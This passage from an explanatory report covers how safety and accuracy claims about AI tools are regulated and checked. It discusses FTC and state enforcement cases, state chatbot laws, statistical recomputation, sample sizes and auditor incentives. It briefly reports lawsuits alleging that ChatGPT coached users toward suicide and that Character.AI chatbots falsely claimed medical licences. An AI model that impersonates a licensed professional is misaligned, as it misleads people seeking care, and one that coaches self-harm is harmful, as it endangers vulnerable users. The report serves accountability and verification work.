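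Evolv had evidence about these limits before the FTC acted. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a 2021 field test of the scanner at a stadium. Evolv released a 25-page report with fairly good results but withheld a 52-page version. The longer version, which a records office gave to the technology firm IPVM by mistake in 2022, recorded a detection rate of only 58% for knives. According to NBC Chicago, the FTC also alleged that Evolv had helped draft the report and removed negative findings.

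The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. It excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more, or bought extra ones more than 45 days after installing the first. Those customers presumably had a better idea of what they were getting. In *Concurring Dissenting Statement Regarding Evolv* (2024), FTC commissioner Holyoak supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and said the agency had challenged its past marketing, not the scanner's core effectiveness.

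The Pieces case is harder to judge. Pieces' software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, and the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Hallucinations are false or misleading statements by a language model. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without a single severe error to support that rate. Checking them at five minutes each would take clinicians 25,000 hours. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but that figure doesn't measure how many had been checked.

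The definition of "severe" matters just as much, because a company could lower its error rate by counting fewer errors as severe. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that the 2024 settlement requires Pieces to publish the definition of any metric it advertises and the method behind it, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. The company must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

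Pieces paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. The state hasn't publicly disproved this, so the case is much weaker evidence of a false claim than the Workado case. The remedy in the Pieces case is still a good model for other tools. For example, a seller of a crisis detector could state what counted as a crisis, who labelled the messages and how many messages there were.

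### Lawsuits over chatbot safety claims

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws over what it had told the public about safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, who accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot coaches people to commit suicide. OpenAI replied that its protections for teenagers are industry-leading and that no system can be perfect, according to the same article. California sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

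Kentucky similarly accuses Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, of misrepresenting its service as safe and appropriate for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

Pennsylvania took a different approach in May 2026, suing Character.AI under medical licensing rules because chatbots on the site had claimed to be licensed medical professionals (Alabama Public Radio, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*, 2026). Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor* reports that one claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and a medical degree from Imperial College London. This kind of case is much easier to prove because the state has to show that the chatbot claimed a licence it didn't have, but doesn't need to measure how often its advice was dangerous. The company argues, among other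 things, that users who have been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably rely on it.

All of these suits concern general-purpose or entertainment chatbots. There is no known public action from 2025 or 2026 over the safety claims of a purpose-built therapy app. That is only weak evidence that such claims are sound, because the FTC rarely announces inquiries before finishing them. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America sent the FTC and officials in every state a complaint about chatbots posing as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio.

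### State laws that ban a claim and laws that ask for proof

Since 2025, states have passed laws specifically about AI therapy and companion chatbots. The law firm Dechert lists Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee among the states that restrict AI from providing mental health services. Some of these laws ban certain claims, while others require safeguards or encourage testing.

| Law | Main rule for sellers | Role of evidence |
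|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Nobody may offer or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it | None; a successful trial doesn't make the claim legal |
| Nevada AB 406 | AI companies may not claim that their systems can provide professional mental health care | None |
| California AB 489 | AI companies may not use terms that imply their system has a healthcare licence | None |
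| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and sellers face limits on sharing users' data | Safety testing and a written policy can help a seller defend itself in court |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots need a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but needn't prove that the procedure works |

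A ban on a claim is easy to enforce because an official only has to read the advertisement. It also prevents the worst misunderstanding, that a licensed person is responsible for the user's care. But it treats tested and untested products alike. In Illinois, a company couldn't sell Therabot as therapy even with its randomised trial as evidence, while a competitor with no trial might avoid the ban by calling its chatbot a self-help companion. The competitor would still need evidence for any benefit it promised, under the general rule on substantiation.

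Utah's law comes closest to requiring proof. To use the defence, a seller must have tested the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that it poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed professional. This standard would be hard to meet if a court takes it literally, because few trials are large enough to measure rare harms. Even so, the defence gives a small company a reason to test early and keep the results.

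Lawmakers are considering further bans on claims. Alston & Bird (2026) describes a federal bill, H.R. 7985, that would bar companies from implying that a chatbot is licensed in professions including healthcare and law. In May 2026, New York's Senate passed a bill that would prevent operators from escaping liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

The better-known frontier AI laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) target large developers of the most powerful models. The RAISE Act's requirements, for example, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Nearly all makers of safety tools fall outside these laws, including a startup that builds a crisis detector on someone else's model.

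### Few cases, small penalties and free tools

These rules mostly take effect after people have relied on a product. No federal agency has to approve a safety claim in advance, except for medical devices that need FDA authorisation. Evolv's scanners were in schools for years before the 2024 order. Calmara was off the market within about four months of launch, but it was a small product, and a published study described its weaknesses.

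Cases about performance are also rare. Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026) lists six major FTC actions on AI up to October 2026. Only three were mainly about whether a product worked as advertised: Evolv, Workado and DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". The largest judgments, $48.6 million and $18 million before partial suspensions, were against two companies accused of making false promises about earnings. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and Evolv paid nothing. The Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) that the agency couldn't obtain refunds through the court procedure it later used against Evolv.

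In an earlier case, the FTC acted against NGL Labs, the maker of an anonymous messaging app, over deceptive claims about AI content moderation. This is the closest case to one about a guardrail.

The FTC narrowed its approach to AI in December 2025, when it set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. It reasoned that a tool isn't illegal just because someone might misuse it. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* notes that exaggerated claims about AI can still lead to action. The FTC also still enforces the rule on health claims, and in 2026 it finalised a $750,000 order against the sellers of TruHeight, supplements advertised as making children taller.

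A free hackathon project may fall outside these rules. The FTC Act covers practices "in or affecting commerce" and mostly doesn't apply to genuine nonprofits, such as many charities and universities. A free product can still be part of a business, but it is unclear whether a student team with no customers, revenue or company would count as one. Even if it did, the Calmara letter suggests that FTC staff would see little reason to pursue a tool with few users. The Kids Help Phone hackathon was Canadian, and Canada's Competition Act also requires performance claims to be based on adequate testing, but it too is aimed at claims that promote a product or business.

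Once someone starts selling the tool, they need evidence for the claims they advertise. FTC staff count websites, press releases, interviews and trade shows as advertising. A founder who copied "deployment-ready" from a hackathon slide into a sales brochure would immediately need evidence for it. So would a company that took the open-source code and repeated the original team's claims.

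## How could claims be checked?

An outsider can often tell in an afternoon whether a claim goes further than its published evidence by reading the seller's documents and doing some arithmetic. Finding out whether the claim is true takes much longer. To confirm that a crisis detector catches at least 90% of crises in a live service, clinicians might have to read about 28,000 conversations. Since regulators bring few cases, buyers, researchers, contest organisers and app stores would have to do most of this checking.

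The idea of making claims that others can check comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which defines a verifiable claim as one that could turn out to be false and that people can test with evidence and argument. "Catches at least 90% of crises" is verifiable once the seller specifies whose crises, but "built with safety at its heart" is not. The report covers AI developers in general, and its ten recommendations include research into outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, and sharing information about incidents.

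Six years later, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessors of the most advanced AI still mostly measured systems rather than confirming specific claims. One reason was that companies' claims were too vague to confirm. Claims about small safety tools have the same problem, so a checker should record a vague claim as unverifiable rather than skip it.

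### Six steps an outsider can follow

1. Copy the exact claim, with the date and web address. Pages change, and a paraphrase can easily turn "helps detect" into "detects".
2. Write down the people, setting and version that the claim covers. If the seller doesn't name them, use what an ordinary buyer would assume.
3. Find the evidence the seller offers, such as a paper, model card or test report. If there seems to be none, ask the seller, and record "none found" rather than "none exists".
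4. Check who labelled the test data and whether any of it helped to build the tool. Ask about close copies too, since one language model may have written both the training and the test examples.
5. Recompute the figures from the counts.
6. Write down the strongest claim the evidence supports and compare it with the original. Send both to the seller before publishing, so that the seller can correct mistakes.

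Recomputing works because the scores from one test constrain each other. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) describe a method that searches for whole-number counts that could produce all the reported scores after rounding. If no counts fit, either a score or the description of the test is wrong. When they applied an earlier version to more than 100 papers about blood vessels in eye images, they found that most of the papers ranked algorithms on figures that weren't comparable.

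Anyone can run the method with the free software *mlscorecheck* (2023). In its worked example, a test has 100 true cases and 1,000 harmless ones. A detector that catches 81 of the true cases and correctly leaves 850 of the harmless ones alone has a recall of 0.81, an accuracy of 0.8464 and an F1 of 0.4894. If the maker had reported an accuracy of 0.8474 with the same recall and F1, no set of counts could produce all three figures. Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because invented figures can be consistent and heavily rounded ones fit many counts.

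### An invented detector that "catches at least 90% of crises"

Suppose a startup sells a crisis detector to helplines, and its website links to a model card with test results.

| Step | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "Catches at least 90% of crises" |
| People, setting and version | The startup names none, so a helpline would assume its own users and the version on sale, 2.0 |
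| Evidence | A test of version 1.0 on 300 messages, 60 of them crises |
| Labels and separation | Two employees wrote and labelled the messages, and the startup states that it used none in training |
| Figures | Recall of 0.95 and accuracy of 0.95 can both be right, but the reported F1 of 0.93 can't |
| Strongest supported claim | "Version 1.0 caught 57 of 60 crisis messages that our staff wrote" |

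With a recall of 0.95 on 60 crises, the detector caught 57 and missed three. An accuracy of 0.95 on 300 messages means 14 to 16 errors in total, so 11 to 13 were false alarms and the F1 must be 0.88 or 0.89. The reported F1 of 0.93 may be a typing error or come from another test, and the startup should be able to explain which.

The 95% interval for 57 out of 60 is about 86% to 98%, so the test doesn't establish "at least 90%" even for messages like these. The startup would also need to argue that staff-written messages resemble those from people in distress, and that version 2.0 works as well as version 1.0. Safety engineers set out such reasoning with a method called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which is useful here because the startup has a claim and some evidence but no argument connecting them. Brundage and colleagues recommended the method in 2020 as a starting point for AI audits.

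### How many crises would support the claim?

If the detector catches 95% of crises in a test, the test needs about 140 confirmed crises for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 90%. If 0.5% of a service's conversations are crises, reviewers would need to read about 28,000 random conversations to find 140 (140 ÷ 0.005). At two minutes each, that would take more than 900 hours.

| Recall in the test | Crises needed to support "at least 90%" | Random conversations to review |
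|---|---|---|
| 92% | About 860 | About 170,000 |
| 95% | About 140 | About 28,000 |
| 97% | About 70 | About 14,000 |

Even 140 crises may not be enough. A detector with a true recall of 95% will sometimes score lower in a test, so it would have only about a 60% chance of passing. To raise that chance to 80%, the startup would need about 240 crises, or 48,000 conversations. These figures also assume that the crises come from different people.

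Medical researchers have to do the same calculation. *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study* gives sample sizes for a study of a prenatal test for sickle cell disease. To show a sensitivity above 99.0% when they expect 99.5%, researchers would need 65,509 pregnancies, including 2,582 affected ones. If they expected the test to catch every case, 6,800 pregnancies, including 268 affected ones, would be enough.

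Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, advises against very large studies unless there is already good reason to expect high accuracy. A startup should therefore begin with bench tests and a small pilot, and pay for the large random sample only if the detector does well in both.

### Cheaper samples and what they miss

Reviewers can avoid most of the work by reading only the conversations with an alarm and one in ten of the others. Suppose the invented detector has a specificity of 0.95 and catches 133 of the 140 crises in 28,000 conversations. It would raise about 1,500 alarms, so reviewers would read about 4,200 conversations.

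Reviewing only a one-in-ten sample of the 26,500 conversations without an alarm makes the estimate of recall much less precise. Those conversations contain only seven missed crises, and about half the time the sample would include none of them. The estimated recall would then be 100%, although the data would be consistent with a recall as low as about 82%. Each missed crisis in the sample would count as ten, so the estimate would be 93% if reviewers found one and 87% if they found two.

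Reviewers could instead use a second detector or a language model to choose which unflagged conversations to read. This finds more missed crises for the same effort but, like Cerebral's list of crisis terms, can leave out kinds of crisis that neither tool recognises. Reviewers would still need to read a small random sample of the other unflagged conversations.

A case-control study, which collects known crises and known harmless conversations separately, is cheaper still. A helpline might use 140 past conversations in which a counsellor called an ambulance, but those crises are probably easier to detect than the ones counsellors missed. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* combines this kind of study with one that enrols people as they arrive, without knowing their condition in advance. It also recommends setting minimum values for sensitivity and specificity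 beforehand and requiring a test to exceed both, which rules out a detector that flags everyone.

A startup could also test in a service where crises are common, such as a suicide line. If 10% of conversations were crises, about 1,400 conversations would be enough. The result would support a claim about that service, but it might not apply to a general wellness app, where users may describe their danger less openly.

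### Who could do the checking?

Several existing institutions could do some of this work. In the AI Airlock programme, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with makers of AI medical devices on testing and regulatory questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media (2026) launched in May, rates AI products for children and plans to publish safety standards and tests that developers can run themselves.

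| Check | Who usually pays | Access needed | How a maker could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set held by a neutral body | A funder, contest organiser or entry fees | A working copy of the tool | Enter many versions and advertise the best score |
| Model card | The maker | None for the reader beyond the published card | Leave out bad results |
| Independent audit | Often the company under audit | Private data, records and staff | Choose a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |
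| Regulator's test programme, such as the AI Airlock | Taxpayers | The tool, the maker's data and sometimes a health service's systems | Present taking part as approval |
| App-store rules | The store | The description, the app and any documents the store requests | Use vague wording, or change the model after review |
| Public standards, such as those planned by the Youth AI Safety Institute | Donors, sometimes including AI companies | Test accounts on the finished product | Tune the product to the published tests |
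| Monitoring after release | The maker or the service that uses the tool | Real conversations and, ideally, what happened afterwards | Count only the cases that the tool flagged |

Hidden test sets suit prototypes best, because a neutral body can test many tools with the same examples and a student team needs only to submit its code. The body has to limit the number of attempts. If a team entered 50 versions that each had a true recall of 0.85 and made independent errors, the best would probably score about 0.95 by chance on a set with 42 crises. Hiding the examples also doesn't fix a badly designed test. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which leading models often answered medical questions correctly after researchers had removed images needed for the answer.

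A model card costs almost nothing and can be very informative, as Mila's was, but its value depends on which errors the maker includes. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives results for SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines. It gave no seriously misleading answers in 333 tests, compared with six in 80 for an ordinary GPT model. It also wrongly declined to answer 35 questions, while the GPT model declined none. A seller could truthfully advertise the absence of seriously misleading answers without mentioning the questions the tool wrongly declined. Workshop participants proposed that makers disclose both rates, for example in a model card.

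App stores have more power over products for the public than any of these, because they can remove an app. Apple's guidelines already require medical apps to disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims about health measurements. A store could extend this rule to claims about detecting suicide risk and require the app's description to link to the evidence. The store couldn't easily judge every study and may be reluctant to remove an app that brings in money, but the link would at least let other people check the evidence.

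### Who pays the auditor matters

A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence that payment affects what auditors report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied auditors who measured pollution from industrial plants. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher.

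According to 3ie, which supported the research, 233 of the 473 plants moved to a new system. Researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other agencies recheck some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking.

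The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a crisis label, on which two competent clinicians may disagree. Still, the findings make the allegations about Delve's auditors easier to understand, since a company that sells quick audits has a reason to prefer auditors who report few problems. A group of helplines could copy the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditor.

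*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers or regulators could pay for audits, but doesn't recommend a particular funding arrangement because there is little evidence on the alternatives. It also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks when a company changes its system. An audit of a crisis detector should therefore name the version tested and list the changes that would make the conclusions invalid, such as a new underlying model or alarm threshold.

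### What the AI Airlock can check

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) illustrates why testing before release isn't enough. TORTUS, a tool that writes clinical notes, had a guardrail against users who try to manipulate the tool. The guardrail significantly reduced content outside the tool's intended purpose in virtual tests, but had no significant effect in real-world conditions because real users weren't trying to manipulate the tool. The report also states that the share of real-world notes containing such content fell from about 39% to 20% with guardrails active, and doesn't reconcile the two results. Another of the tool's safeguards may account for the fall.

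The guardrail could still be worth having, since an attack may come later. But its maker couldn't use the virtual result to claim that it improves ordinary notes.

The AI Airlock programme is too small to check many tools. Its second phase drew 51 applicants, 76% of them micro or small enterprises, and accepted seven. Health Tech World's *MHRA expands AI Airlock programme with a £3.6 million funding boost* (2026) reports funding of £1.2 million a year until 2029. Split among seven products a year, that would be about £170,000 each.

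Taking part in the AI Airlock also doesn't mean that a product has passed a government test. The MHRA advised on the tests, but the makers ran all of them and analysed the results, according to the agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. A seller can therefore accurately write "we took part in the AI Airlock" but not "tested by the MHRA". The third phase opened in October 2026 and concentrates on monitoring after release, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* web page.

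### When the company disputes the check

The Youth AI Safety Institute has already checked safeguards that OpenAI advertised for ChatGPT for Teens, which launched in August 2026. OpenAI had promised, among other things, to notify parents about dangerous chats. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is based on tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Testers judged that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Parents' accounts received no alerts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen newly linked accounts. They received alerts only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

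According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. This could be right, because accounts with weeks of history would also have had time to link. The institute's explanation, that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying conversations, fits the same results. Testers could find out which explanation is right by linking new accounts, waiting two days and then sending the same messages.

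OpenAI also answered that its own data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. This answer is weaker because displays could increase while ChatGPT still failed to show the information in a quarter of the cases that needed it.

The institute and OpenAI also disagreed about the purpose of Study Hours, which are periods set by parents when new chats are meant to guide a student rather than give answers. The institute counted a student's ability to leave this mode as a failure, while OpenAI said the flexibility was deliberate. Checkers can avoid some of these disputes if, before testing, they write down how they interpret a claim and ask the company whether it agrees.

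The institute has an annual budget of $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). Its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation. The institute says funders don't influence its results. Its harsh rating of ChatGPT supports this, but one rating can't rule out that it treats funders more gently in less visible decisions.

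The Youth AI Safety Institute has recruited Crisis Text Line, which has handled more than 12 million crisis conversations in the US, for its future standards on self-harm and suicide (*A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards*). That experience should help with indirect language, which testers often have to invent. The planned tests will be public, like VERA-MH, so the institute would need to keep some examples hidden to detect when developers tune their products to pass.

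In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney, who leads such assessments, explains that a full one can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed. Torney adds that a researcher with a test account doesn't use the product as a teenager does in daily life, and that a scoring guide may reflect only one team's judgment. Faster tests usually leave out the finished product's filters and parental controls.

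Monitoring after release avoids both problems because it covers the current product and its real users, but the maker controls most of the data. A service that buys a detector could use the contract to secure its own staff's right to review a random sample of unflagged conversations each month. For a tool already in use, this is probably the most valuable check in the table.

### Rules for hackathons

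Contest organisers can prevent many overclaims cheaply, because they write the rules and see every project before the public does. Four rules would cover most of the problem:

- Every project page must state what the team did not test, such as real users, other languages, indirect wording or people trying to evade the tool. The same statement must appear in the code's main documentation file, which people are more likely to copy than the slides.
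- Every score must come with its counts and the name of the test set.
- The judges must include a clinician, who can require a team to reword a clinical claim before the organisers publish it.
- Teams may not use words such as "clinically validated", "proven", "safe", "compliant" or "deployment-ready" unless they link to evidence for that specific claim.

The Kids Help Phone event already had clinical psychologists among its judges, so the third rule would mostly give them a defined task. A clinician who spent five minutes on each team's claims would need almost seven hours to check 80 teams, but less than an hour to check ten finalists.

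Teams could get around a list of banned words by writing "clinician-grade" instead, so the rule should cover any phrase with the same meaning and treat the list as examples. Judges should also promise not to mark a team down for admitting a limitation, because otherwise the first rule would penalize the most honest teams.

### How to count overclaims

Nobody knows how common overclaims are on hackathon and open-source project pages, but two people could find out in a few weeks.

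Researchers could first list every public project page from chosen events and code-sharing sites over a set period, and keep those that fit a written definition of a safety tool. They would then draw 400 of these pages at random and save copies the same day. Searching for phrases like "clinically proven" would be quicker but couldn't show what share of pages make strong claims, because it would find only pages that do.

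Both coders would then read every page without seeing each other's answers. For each claim they would record the exact words, the type of claim, the evidence offered, and whether the claim goes beyond that evidence, with "can't tell" as an option. They should practise on 30 pages outside the sample and rewrite any category they often disagree on. After the main coding, they would publish their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, and a third person would settle the remaining disagreements.

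If 30% of the 400 pages contained an overclaim, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. With 100 pages, it would be about 9 points. At 20 minutes a page, the 400 pages would take each coder about 133 hours. The 80 Kids Help Phone entries would take about 27 hours, if Mila shared them all.

The coders should report the share of pages with at least one overclaim separately from the share of claims that are overclaims, because a single page might contain ten. They should also email the teams to ask for evidence missing from the page, so they can distinguish teams that ran a good test but forgot to link to it from teams that never ran one.

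### Would these checks burden small teams?

A strict rule could do harm. If every crisis detector needed a review of 28,000 conversations before release, only large companies could offer one, even if a student team had built something better. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that someone has to pay for audits. A small charity could easily spend more on an audit than on the tool.

The amount of checking should depend on the claim, as it does in clinical trials. A team that writes "experimental, tested on 300 messages written by our staff" needs no outside audit and could probably fill in the required statement in an hour. A team needs the 28,000 conversations only if it wants to advertise "at least 90%" for a live service, and by then it may have a customer to share the cost.

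Organisations can also pool the work. Tobey and colleagues describe how the Health AI Partnership, led by Duke University's innovation institute, has piloted a network that helps local health organisations evaluate AI tools when they can't do it alone. Five helplines could each review 5,600 conversations, for a total of 28,000. The result would support a claim about the five combined, but a helpline whose users write very differently would still need its own test.

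The team would have to hold back some true claims until someone paid for a test. In the meantime, a helpline could try the detector alongside its usual procedures, with staff reading a random sample of the conversations the detector didn't flag. The helpline would get some benefit early, and the team would start to collect the evidence it lacks.
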